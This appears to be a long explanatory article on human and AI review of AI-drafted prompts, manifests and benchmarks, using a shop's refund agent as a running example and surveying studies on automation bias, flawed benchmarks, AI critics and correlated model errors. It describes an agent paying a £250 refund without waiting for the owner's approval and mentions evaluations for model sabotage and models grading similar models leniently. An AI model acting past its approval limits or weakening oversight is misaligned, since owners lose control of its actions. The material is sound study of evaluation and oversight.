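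Models can also write items that few people would or could write. Gemini 1.5 Pro generated the Wikipedia questions behind MultiWikiQA-IS in 306 languages, and finding people to write questions in all of them would be hard. The Icelandic audit shows what can go wrong when no speaker of the language corrects the result, but in many languages the alternative may be no test at all. Having a native speaker check a random sample would at least show whether a set is usable.

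The case for AI-written evaluation data is strongest for rare behaviours. Researchers might want to know whether a model would sabotage a long task, or what it would do with private information that could clear somebody of an accusation. Ordinary conversations contain few examples of either, and a single hand-written scenario can't show how often a model misbehaves. Bloom can produce a hundred different scenarios for one behaviour. A few poor ones do limited harm, because the researchers want conversations worth reading as well as a rate of misbehaviour.

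A similar approach would suit the shop's owner. A model can list fifty unusual requests in a minute, including some she would not have thought of. She would do better to write the answer keys herself, because each one is a decision about her policy.

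## Which errors do human reviewers catch, and which do they miss?

The owner of the kitchenware shop could find some of the mistakes in her refund agent's files by reading them carefully, but she would have to do something other than read to find the rest.

| What a reviewer has to do | A possible mistake in the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Read the text | The prompt forbids refunds on sale items, then offers a refund for any damaged item |
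| Know the subject or work out the answer | The key to item 131 turns away a customer who received the knife 26 days ago |
| Run the artifact | The agent sends the owner a note about a £250 refund and pays it without waiting |
| Look at the whole set | 150 of the 200 answer keys say "refuse" |
| Know what ought to be there | Nothing covers customers who paid with a gift card |

Reviewers can see contradictions, broken formatting and plain falsehoods on the page. For example, the prompt's rules for sale items and damaged items are one line apart, and they conflict when a dish from the sale is cracked. A reviewer has to read carefully to notice the conflict but needs no special knowledge.

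Item 131 is harder to check. The owner has to notice that the customer bought the knife 33 days ago but received it 26 days ago, then decide which date her policy goes by. If she reads the key, "Refuse: more than 30 days since purchase", and approves it, she has checked only that 33 is more than 30. A hired reviewer who doesn't know the policy can do no better. Sometimes the owner doesn't know enough either. If the shop is in Britain, a consumer lawyer would object to "Sale items are final", because people there who buy online can generally cancel within 14 days of delivery, even if the item was on sale. The owner wrote that rule herself, so she wouldn't find the problem by comparing the draft with her own paragraph.

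The instruction to pass refunds over £200 to the owner reads like an approval rule, but the message_owner tool only sends a note, and there is no instruction to wait for an answer. A very attentive reader might predict that the agent will send the note and pay in the next step, but anyone would see it in a trial run. Similarly, nearly all of Han and Kim's optimized prompts kept the wording of requirements that the model's replies then broke.

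Reviewers can also miss faults that appear only across the whole dataset. If the answer key for 150 of the 200 items is "refuse", each key may be right, but an agent that turned away every customer would score 75%. The owner has to count the answers to notice this. Reviewers can miss low difficulty in the same way. In Gill and colleagues' study, researchers who judged items one pair at a time often preferred the AI-written ones, on which models scored higher.

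With an omission, such as the missing rule on gift cards, even counting doesn't help unless the owner already knows what to count.

The purchase-date rule passes nearly all of these checks because the prompt and the answer key for item 131 both contain it. The manifest has the agent look up the order's dates but doesn't specify which one matters, so the prompt's rule still applies. The owner therefore finds no conflict between the files, and the tests pass. To catch the error, she has to compare the files with something outside them, such as her own intention or, later, a customer's complaint.

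### How many flawed items remain

Reviewers won't catch everything, so anyone who uses a test set needs to know how many flawed items are still in it. If reviewers catch 70% of the flawed items, wrongly reject 2% of the sound ones, and remove everything they reject, what remains of a 1,000-item draft depends heavily on how many of its items were flawed.

| | Better draft | Worse draft |
|---|---|---|
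| Flawed items at the start | 50 | 200 |
| Flawed items removed | 35 | 140 |
| Flawed items left | 15 | 60 |
| Sound items wrongly removed | 19 | 16 |
| Sound items left | 931 | 784 |
| Residual error rate | 15 / 946 = 1.6% | 60 / 844 = 7.1% |

In general, if *p* is the share of flawed items in the draft, *c* the share of these that reviewers catch and *f* the share of sound items they wrongly reject, then

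$$\text{residual error rate}=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

The reviewers are equally good in both columns, but the error rate after review is more than four times as high for the worse draft. A team that switches to a cheaper drafting model can therefore end up with a worse test set even if its review stays the same.

Reviewers remove 54 items from the better draft, and 19 of those are sound. If the 19 are mostly unusual items that look wrong because their answers are surprising, review has made the test easier.

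### Slips and misunderstandings

The 70% in this example is an average, and real catch rates vary widely by type of error. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a claim about it, for example that a company's 2020 emissions in one category were 533 tonnes "according to the AI". The researchers had written the claims themselves, which let them choose the location and type of each error.

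| Planted error | Workers who caught it, % |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82 |
| Right number from the wrong year or category | about 77 |
| Number that breaks the rules for what counts | 31 |

The rules were at the bottom of every screen, so workers who missed these errors had the information they needed, but they had to understand it and apply it to the table. Workers had a similar problem with one suggestion that was right. To see why it was right, they had to know that companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two ways, and only 21% judged it correctly.

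The researchers scored each worker on only seven tables, four of which contained an error, so some of the differences in these rates may come from the particular tables. Overall accuracy was between 66% and 68%, compared with 57% for a worker who rejected all seven suggestions without looking.

If the same catch rates applied to a test set with 100 digit slips and 100 rule errors, 18 slips and 69 rule errors would remain. Rule errors would then make up 79% of the flaws, up from half. The set would look cleaner to a later reader because most of the easily spotted mistakes would be gone.

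In Beck and colleagues' study, workers spent an average of 54 seconds on screens with a wrong suggestion and 55 on screens with a right one, so the errors did not slow them down. Workers who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Requiring workers to type in the correct value after rejecting a suggestion made them reject fewer suggestions, both wrong and right, and hardly changed their accuracy. Three bad suggestions at the start didn't make workers more suspicious afterwards, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no clear difference.

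Every worker in the experiment saw suggestions, so the experiment can't show how many of these errors workers would have made without suggestions. Their task was fairly close to checking an answer key. Checking a prompt or a manifest is different because there is often no table to compare the text with.

### Benchmarks that experts had screened

Some of the most widely used test sets in AI kept many flaws even after specialists had examined every item.

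SWE-bench is a set of programming problems that checks a model's fix for a reported bug with the tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. Some of those tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had expert software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. OpenAI kept 500 and released them in 2024 as SWE-bench Verified.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what the three reviewers missed. OpenAI took the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts and gave each to at least six engineers. Another team rechecked every issue they raised. In the end, 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

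- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One description asked for a program to read Python's type hints, and the tests then failed any solution that lacked a function named get_annotation, a name the description never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description had left out. One set of tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one of them.
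- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

OpenAI audited only problems that a good model often failed, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole set. Flawed items are more common among such failures. Suppose a model is tested on the 946 items left from the better draft above and never gets credit on a flawed one. If it solves 60% of the sound items, it fails 387 items in all, and only 4% of those are flawed. If it solves 98% of the sound items, it fails 34, and 44% of those are flawed. The stronger model's failures are therefore a much better guide to the errors in the same set.

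The audit found about 82 flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified, or 16.4% of the 500. This is a minimum, because the 362 problems it didn't cover may contain more. An agent that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%, slightly above the best published score at the time, 80.9%.

The three experts probably missed so many flaws because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. If each expert had independently caught 70% of the flaws, all three would have missed the same flaw only 2.7% of the time. The developers' own fix contains get_annotation, so the tests look right to a reviewer who reads them beside it. The reviewer has to imagine a different correct solution to see the flaw, and the models supplied such solutions when they failed. The later audit may also have used a stricter standard, which would make the original review look worse than it was.

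Some flawed problems also rewarded models for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. An equally capable model that had not seen the answer would fail such a task, so the task can put the worse system ahead, as item 87 in the refund agent's test set can.

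OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that set too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A program had built the tasks from code, tests and discussions that the original developers wrote for one another. For the audit, an automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken.

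The engineers were more likely than the agents to report tests that checked too little and could let an incomplete fix pass. They chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. A model can score well even when tasks have such flaws. The best model passed 80.3% of the tasks and failed 19.7%. Even by the lower count, 27.4% of the tasks were broken, so at least 7.7% of the tasks must have been broken ones that the model passed.

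Neither detailed review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a programmer who says he audited the entire set and found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. "Unsolvable" is narrower than "broken", which also includes tasks that are too easy to pass, so the two estimates don't necessarily conflict.

Mathematics has the same problem. In June 2026, the research organization Epoch AI published a corrected version of its FrontierMath problems that addressed errors in 42% of them.

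All these sets consist largely of problems people wrote or material drawn from people's work, so they provide evidence about the limits of review but not about whether AI systems draft better or worse items than people do. If anything, AI-written items are harder to review, because a model has already proposed an answer.

### Seeing the model's answer first

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call *anchoring*. When that answer comes from a machine, anchoring can add to automation bias. Measuring the effect requires a comparison group that works without suggestions.

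Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included such a group and fixed their hypotheses in advance. They had 410 online workers label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, the excerpts came from conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Workers chose from 20 labels, such as a wish to get back to normal or advice from family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if three of them chose it. Some workers had no AI suggestions, and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they could ignore.

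| New York excerpts | Workers alone | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between workers' labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's score against the workers' labels (F1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |

The F1 score combines the share of GPT-4's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4's labels were the same in both columns, but its score rose by 0.32 because the people who made the answer key had seen its labels. A similar test with Llama, another model, produced almost the same increase.

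This finding applies to evaluation datasets because the workers' labels serve as an answer key. If a company has a model draft the key and people approve it, the company may be measuring how persuasive the draft was. The effect can also change what people conclude from the data. Workers on their own found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data. When GPT-4's suggestions appeared as text beside the excerpt, they found 19.

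The workers may sometimes have been right to follow GPT-4. The labels are open to interpretation, people working alone often disagreed about them, and a good suggestion can help a tired reader notice something they missed. But Schroeder and colleagues point out that agreement between reviewers proves little when they have all seen the same suggestion. Approval of an answer key by five people is therefore weaker evidence than five people writing the same key independently.

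The suggestions did not save time either, although workers spent some of the extra seconds answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. Workers who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the other workers, so they had not stopped paying attention altogether.

### Are experts less affected?

Expertise helps a reviewer recognize a wrong answer, but it doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. In *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024), expert annotators' labels matched a model's 43.9% of the time when the annotators worked alone and 71.5% when they saw its suggestions.

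The effect was smaller among the medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images, saw an AI estimate and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of these changes, 29 were corrections and 38 replaced a right judgement with a wrong one. The study therefore puts automation bias at about 7% (38 of 560). But the 560 include cases where the AI was right or agreed with the expert, so the chance of giving way to bad advice must have been higher. Under time pressure, experts gave way about as often, but their estimates seemed to be further from the truth.

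The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, though its list of nine includes one study twice. All four tested experts on tasks from their own field, as did three others that found only weak bias. Most of the clearer cases involved online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether an offender would commit another crime. The survey suggests that those workers had little reason to check the AI's advice.

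That explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in more than motivation, since experts and online workers also differ in knowledge. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus did not improve accuracy, perhaps because it was small or because the workers were already trying. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats automation bias as a continuing problem, and says the size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

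The shop's owner knows the business and has a stake in it, so she should do better than a stranger on the questions she thinks to ask. She may still anchor on "within 30 days of purchase", because she had never decided the point herself and has no judgement to compare with the draft.

None of these experiments measured how many planted errors people found in a prompt or manifest. Researchers could test this fairly easily by adding a contradiction, an unsafe permission and an outdated command to a real manifest and asking developers to review it, much as researchers plant errors to test AI critics. Until someone does, the 31% for rule errors and the 7% for the tissue images can suggest which mistakes to worry about, but not how often reviewers would catch them in a manifest.

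### When the answer key is wrong

Someone has to decide what counts as an error before anyone can calculate a catch rate. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, tested how much that decision matters. They had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for signs of arthritis, once alone and once with a deliberately imperfect AI classifier. They then scored the same decisions separately against the labels in a public database and the judgement of a new panel of one radiologist and two trainees.

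The AI's help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when scored against the public labels, a statistically significant gain. The panel considered 23 of the 50 images too uncertain to call either way. On the other 27, scored against the panel's labels, accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8% with the AI's help, which was not significant in the main analysis. The measured rate of over-reliance, meaning agreement with the AI when it was wrong, fell from 15.6% of decisions under the public labels to 7.8% under the panel's. A little over half of that fall came from leaving out the uncertain images and the rest from the changed labels.

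Most of the apparent benefit came from the 23 uncertain images. After seeing the AI's answer, students moved towards the public label on those images 116 times and away from it 26 times. The classifier was trained on labels from the same database, so students may have been learning the database's conventions as much as getting help with seeing arthritis.

The panel may have been wrong. Its members agreed only slightly on the exact grades before discussing them, and Baltay and colleagues treat their judgement as a competing standard, not as the truth. The study is small, and its reviewers were teenagers with no medical training. But the difficulty would remain with better reviewers. If the shop's owner used her model-written key to test an assistant's reviewing skills, the assistant would lose a point for correctly objecting to item 131.

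### Do explanations help?

Seeing a model's justification does not necessarily help a reviewer judge its answer. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition-level mathematics problems, drawn from a set of 40. Each student judged eight answers without the model's justification and eight others with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it.

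The sample is far too small to show that justifications do harm. Each condition had 152 judgements, so the gap is about four judgements. Even if we treat every judgement as independent, which overstates the precision, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 11 percentage points to a gain of about 6. It makes a very large benefit unlikely for similar students on similar problems. These students had passed a placement test and could evidently work out many of the answers themselves.

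A justification may be more useful to a reviewer who can't reason before judging. Zhu and colleagues also had three small language models judge the same answers without reasoning first. Their accuracy was 55.0% when they saw only the answer, barely better than guessing, and 84.8% when they also saw the justification.

How a model has learned to explain itself may also affect whether reviewers catch its errors. Zhu and colleagues tested versions of two open models from successive stages of training, again with language models as the judges. Without seeing a justification, the judges accepted some of the wrong answers that one model, Tulu3.1-8B, gave to grade-school mathematics problems. Seeing the model's justifications led them to reject 71.7% of these answers before the model was trained on preferences between answers, but only 60.2% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training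 removed clues by making every explanation more fluent, including those for wrong answers. They did not test this on people.

The refund agent's answer keys also come with reasons. "Refuse: more than 30 days since purchase" is a consistent explanation, but it contains the mistake. Zhu and colleagues found that adding outside information, such as the results of a fact check, helped the judges, but rewording the justifications did not. For item 131, that information would be the owner's decision about when the 30 days start.

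### How little review a dataset may get

Dataset papers often report that people checked the items, but the check may cover only a small sample. *BioMol-MQA* (Sengupta, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,683 questions that GPT-4.1 wrote about drugs and their interactions. One co-author, a doctoral student in bioinformatics, rated 100 randomly chosen questions with their answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the same 100.

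The sample was 6% of the set, and its only human rater had a stake in the result. Sengupta and colleagues at least report who rated it and how many questions the student saw, so readers can judge the review.

The ratings are less reassuring than they look. The student gave each of 100 questions 0, 1 or 2 points for whether a reader could derive the answer from the supplied data. The average was 1.79, so between 11 and 21 questions fell short of full marks. All 1,683 questions went into the published training, validation and test sets, and rating a sample could not fix any faults in the 1,583 that nobody rated.

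The rating guide also limited which errors the student could find. For 699 questions, the supplied data included chemical interactions that GPT-4o had proposed between drug molecules. The guide's criteria covered whether an answer followed from the data and whether a question assumed anything beyond it, but not whether the proposed interactions were real. A question based entirely on an invented interaction could therefore still earn full marks.

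## What makes human review more reliable?

Beck and colleagues found that paying online workers for accuracy made no clear difference to how well they checked emissions figures, so telling reviewers to concentrate probably won't achieve much. Changing what reviewers do looks more promising. For example, they can run a prompt as well as read it, or answer a test item before they see the answer key. Researchers have tried many of these remedies only on program code or scientific papers, so the results may not apply to prompts, manifests and evaluation datasets.

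### Running the artifact

A model can follow a reasonable-looking instruction in an unexpected way, so a reviewer needs to see what it does. Suppose the owner of the kitchenware shop has a revised prompt for her refund agent and runs the old and new versions on the same 50 requests:

| Number of requests | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 35 | 5 |
| Old prompt wrong | 8 | 2 |

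The old prompt got 40 requests right and the new one got 43. The new prompt fixed eight answers and broke five. If the two prompts were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 58% of the time, so she has little reason to think the new one is better. She should still read the five broken answers, because they may have something in common, such as a damaged item.

For SkillsBench, Li and colleagues had reviewers run each task with and without its skills, using several agents, before accepting it. In the main evaluation, each attempt started in a fresh copy of the same environment. The owner should also run each request several times, since a model's answer to the same request can vary from day to day.

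Like Han and Kim, she needs to count things outside her main score, such as how often the agent issues a refund before looking up the order. Automatically rejecting any prompt that breaks something would be too crude, since that safeguard erased Han and Kim's whole accuracy gain. The agent's issue_refund tool pays immediately, so the trial needs a dummy version that records the payment without making it.

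A trial run can reveal only the faults that its requests trigger. If none of the 50 customers paid with a gift card, the missing rule stays hidden. So does any mistake that the answer key shares. Cost can also limit the number of runs. In SkillsBench, the average cost of one attempt at a task ranged from $0.15 to $22.70, depending on the agent and the condition.

### Answering before reading the key

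The owner could check her test set by hiding the answers and deciding each case herself. On item 131, she would have to choose whether the purchase date or the delivery date counts, and if she decided on a refund, she would easily see that her decision conflicts with the answer key.

The evidence for answering first is mostly indirect. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, people who saw GPT-4's suggestions chose labels that overlapped far more with the model's own than people who worked alone did. Unaided answers therefore contain information that is lost when people start from a draft. However, the experiment didn't test whether answering first exposes more faulty answer keys.

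Answering before seeing the AI's answer doesn't fully protect reviewers either. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first and still sometimes replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one after seeing the AI's. If the owner writes down her first answers, someone can at least check each case in which she later changed her mind.

The method takes longer than reading, and it needs a reviewer who can work out the answer. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the key is wrong, because the reviewer may have miscounted the days or the request may be ambiguous. A prompt or manifest has no key to hide, so the nearest equivalent is for the owner to list the decisions the text should contain before she opens the draft.

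### Sampling the items and testing the reviewer

Reviewers of a large dataset often read only a sample. If a share *p* of the items is flawed, the chance of finding no flaw in *n* random items is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If 3% of items are flawed, a sample of 100 has just under a 5% chance of containing no flaws. A clean sample of 100 therefore rules out flaw rates above about 3% at the 95% confidence level, but it can't rule out 2%. For a clean sample, the upper bound is about three divided by the number of items, so a reviewer needs about 300 items without a flaw to bring it down to 1%. If the reviewer finds two flaws in 100 items, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

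The bound is a little tighter when the sample is a large part of the set. If the owner reads 100 of her 200 items and finds no flaws, she can be 95% confident that at most four items, or 2% of the set, are flawed.

These figures assume that she picks the items at random and recognizes every flaw she sees. If she recognizes only 70% of flaws and finds none in a sample of 100, she can rule out only flaw rates above about 4.2%. In Beck and colleagues' study, 31% of workers caught the rule errors. At that detection rate, the bound would be 9.5%. A large sample therefore provides little assurance if the reviewer is likely to miss the kind of error it contains.

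The owner can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. Suppose she adds 20 faulty items before her assistant reviews the set. The assistant finds 14 of them, or 70%, along with 21 real faults. If the assistant is equally good at finding both kinds, the set had about 30 real faults and about nine remain. Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate, though. The true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would leave between about four and 23 real faults. The owner also has to keep a list of the planted items so she can remove them afterward.

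The estimate's accuracy depends on how closely the planted errors resemble real ones, and a close resemblance is hard to achieve. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts, though the researchers didn't strictly enforce that check. The planted bugs were more severe on average than bugs that reviewers had caught in ordinary work, and harder for people to find. But the ordinary bugs were an easy sample, since somebody had already caught each of them.

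For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted errors in psychology papers. His first errors were too basic to make a useful test, because current models found them easily. To make useful errors, he had to delete information as well as insert mistakes.

### AI critics

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they had trained to criticize code. They compared it with contractors who had a median of five years' experience in Python. The contractors reviewed the same kind of code, spent about 50 minutes on each piece and could run it. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did, and so did ChatGPT without the special training. The researchers thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments and, to a lesser extent, because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

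CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, and longer critiques tended to contain more real bugs and more imaginary ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted comments and less often added their own, so they seem to have helped mostly by removing false alarms and probably added little where CriticGPT had missed a bug.

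Litvak tested newer systems on ten psychology papers containing 100 planted errors. The table shows how many errors some of the systems caught and how many comments they made in total.

| System | Planted errors caught | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 |
| Refine.ink, a commercial service | 57 | 305 |
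| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | 30 | 125 |

All the systems together caught 93 errors, and the general-purpose models alone caught 91. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the benefit came from using different systems. Litvak cites a similar test by Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago. It covered eight scientific fields, and the best configuration recovered 71.6% of the planted errors.

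All seven errors that no system caught were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about pre-registration (publishing a study's plan before running it) and about whether the authors had reported everything they measured. A careful reviewer would have asked for both. The missing gift-card rule in the refund agent's prompt is also an omission. A critic might catch more omissions if the owner also gave it a list of topics the prompt should cover, so that it could check each one.

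Litvak didn't measure how many of the comments were false alarms. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper and caught about seven planted errors. The other comments may describe real weaknesses in the original papers or imaginary ones. Litvak only spot-checked the planted errors, and a language model decided whether a comment matched one. Small differences between systems therefore mean little, but these two problems are unlikely to explain the gap between 71 and 93.

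Two larger studies looked at AI reviews of real papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They also picked the best human reviewer for each paper.

| Average per paper | Best human reviewer | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
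|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct criticisms, % | 92.3 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 81.9 |
| Correct, significant and well supported, % | 48.2 | 60.0 | 53.1 | 50.2 |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often, but their correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2's advantage on the combined measure was statistically significant. The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviewers could list as many as they liked. The limit may have raised the AI reviewers' averages, since a reviewer who must choose five points will probably leave out the trivial ones.

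AI and human reviewers also noticed different problems. About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review, and 82% of those were correct. But the three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the human reviewers' criticisms. Kim, Yoon and colleagues therefore recommend using AI reviewers alongside human ones. Their scientists identified three main causes of incorrect AI criticisms: not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and exaggerating minor issues.

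The organizers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, reached a similar view after adding one clearly labelled AI review to each of 22,977 papers. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), 46.6% of the reviewers and committee members who answered a survey agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, while 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their evaluation of the paper. Respondents chose whether to take part, and nobody checked their opinions against a list of known errors.

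It is unclear how well these critics would work on prompts and manifests. Omissions would probably still be hard to catch, because nothing in a refund prompt points to the missing gift-card rule. The catch rates would probably be different, because models have learned from many scientific papers what a methods section should contain, but they have no information about what the shop's owner wants unless she provides it. But a manifest is usually much shorter than a paper, so it should be easier for a critic to keep track of the whole text and detect a contradiction.

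### When the writer and the critic make the same mistakes

A second checker is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. If two checkers each miss 30% of the errors and their misses are independent, they both miss only 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In general, if each checker misses a share *q* and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=q^2+\rho\,q(1-q)$$

If each checker misses 30% of the errors (*q* = 0.3) and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 19.5%. With a correlation of 1, the pair misses 30%, the same as one checker alone.

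*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when the two came from different companies.

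Some of this agreement may be harmless. One wrong option is often more tempting than the others, so people might agree on it too. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer also count as sharing a mistake. The 60% figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it isn't the chance that a second model misses an error. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a more useful measure for this purpose, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when at least one of them is wrong.

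Measures of similarity also have to allow for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance alone. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from this formula:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

If the two models actually agree on 91% of questions, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18, or 0.5. For two equally accurate models, κ equals *ρ* above. Goel and colleagues' version of κ also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

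Researchers found that models grade similar models too generously. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and Llama 51%. Across nine judges, similarity was still linked to higher marks after the researchers accounted for accuracy. They also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

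*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) also found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If two critics each missed 30% of mistakes alone, and their misses were correlated that strongly, together they would miss about 25%. This is only an illustration, because forecasting an event is a different task from finding a mistake in a text.

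Pooling the findings of several critics keeps correct findings that a majority vote would discard because only one or two critics made them, but it gives people much more to read. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Litvak pooled findings by counting every error that any system caught. The eleven systems in his comparison made 3,641 comments on ten papers, including duplicates.

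His results also show shared blind spots, despite the large gain from pooling. Together, the eleven systems missed seven of the 100 planted errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing any particular error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and they would almost certainly have caught all 100. In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study, pairs of criticisms from different AI reviewers matched about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for pairs from different human reviewers.

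It is sensible for the shop's owner to have one company's model draft her prompt and another's critique it, but this may not be enough. Both models could assume that the 30 days run from purchase because that is a common rule. The check would be more independent if she gave the critic information the drafting model lacked, such as past refund decisions. A few refunds to customers whose parcels arrived late would contradict the draft.

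### Sending doubtful cases to people

AI checkers can also decide which items people need to see. Wei, Min and colleagues (2026), in *EPIQAL*, used this method for a set of 1,432 questions about epidemiology, each based on a research article. A Qwen model wrote the questions and answer options. Three models from other companies then checked whether the evidence supported each option's label as right or wrong. Each checker voted three times, giving nine votes in all:

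- With fewer than five votes to keep an option, the system rejected it.
- With exactly five, it sent the option to a person.
- With six or more, it accepted the option.

The checkers settled over 96% of the options without a person. The rule is less cautious than it looks, because it detects inconsistent votes from a single model more reliably than disagreement between models. An option reaches a person only when at least one checker changes its vote across the three tries. If each checker votes the same way every time, the total can only be 0, 3, 6 or 9, and none of these totals leads to human review. Two checkers that consistently approve a wrong option therefore outvote a third that consistently rejects it.

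Human reviewers had one more chance to catch wrongly accepted options after the dataset was complete. Three doctoral students with biomedical training scored a sample of 120 questions, or 8.4% of the set, and an epidemiology specialist scored 30 without seeing the students' ratings. On a scale from 1 to 3, the correctness of the answers averaged at least 2.81 in each of the three parts of the set. That is good, but each part had 40 questions and three raters, so an average of 2.81 could include as many as 11 ratings of "poor" out of 120. Reviewers could use the sample to estimate how common errors were, but checking it couldn't remove errors from the other 92% of the questions.

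Wei and colleagues acknowledge that errors may remain and that models from different companies can share blind spots. Review would be more reliable if the system sent a person every option on which the checkers disagree, even when each checker is consistent, and if people also read a random sample of the accepted options. Reading 300 of the roughly 6,100 options in the finished set would cover about 5% of them. If a competent reader found no errors in those 300, the error rate would probably be below about 1%.

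### Keeping people in the drafting

People can also make decisions while a prompt is being developed. Promptimizer optimizes prompts for personal filters that pick out certain comments on social media. It finds comments the current filter got wrong, groups them by likely cause and proposes small changes to the rules. The user can choose which mistakes matter, explain why they are mistakes and select one of the proposed changes.

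In *Promptimizer*, Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025) had 16 social-media users, mostly graduate students, compare their tool, which lets users steer changes to a prompt, with ProTeGi, an optimizer that rewrites prompts without further guidance. Both methods started from the same filter and ran for three rounds. All 16 users preferred steering the changes themselves. They also found Promptimizer's changes easier to understand and thought their filters worked better with it. On 100 test comments that each user had labelled, the average F1 score was 0.756 with Promptimizer and 0.749 with ProTeGi, a difference that isn't statistically significant.

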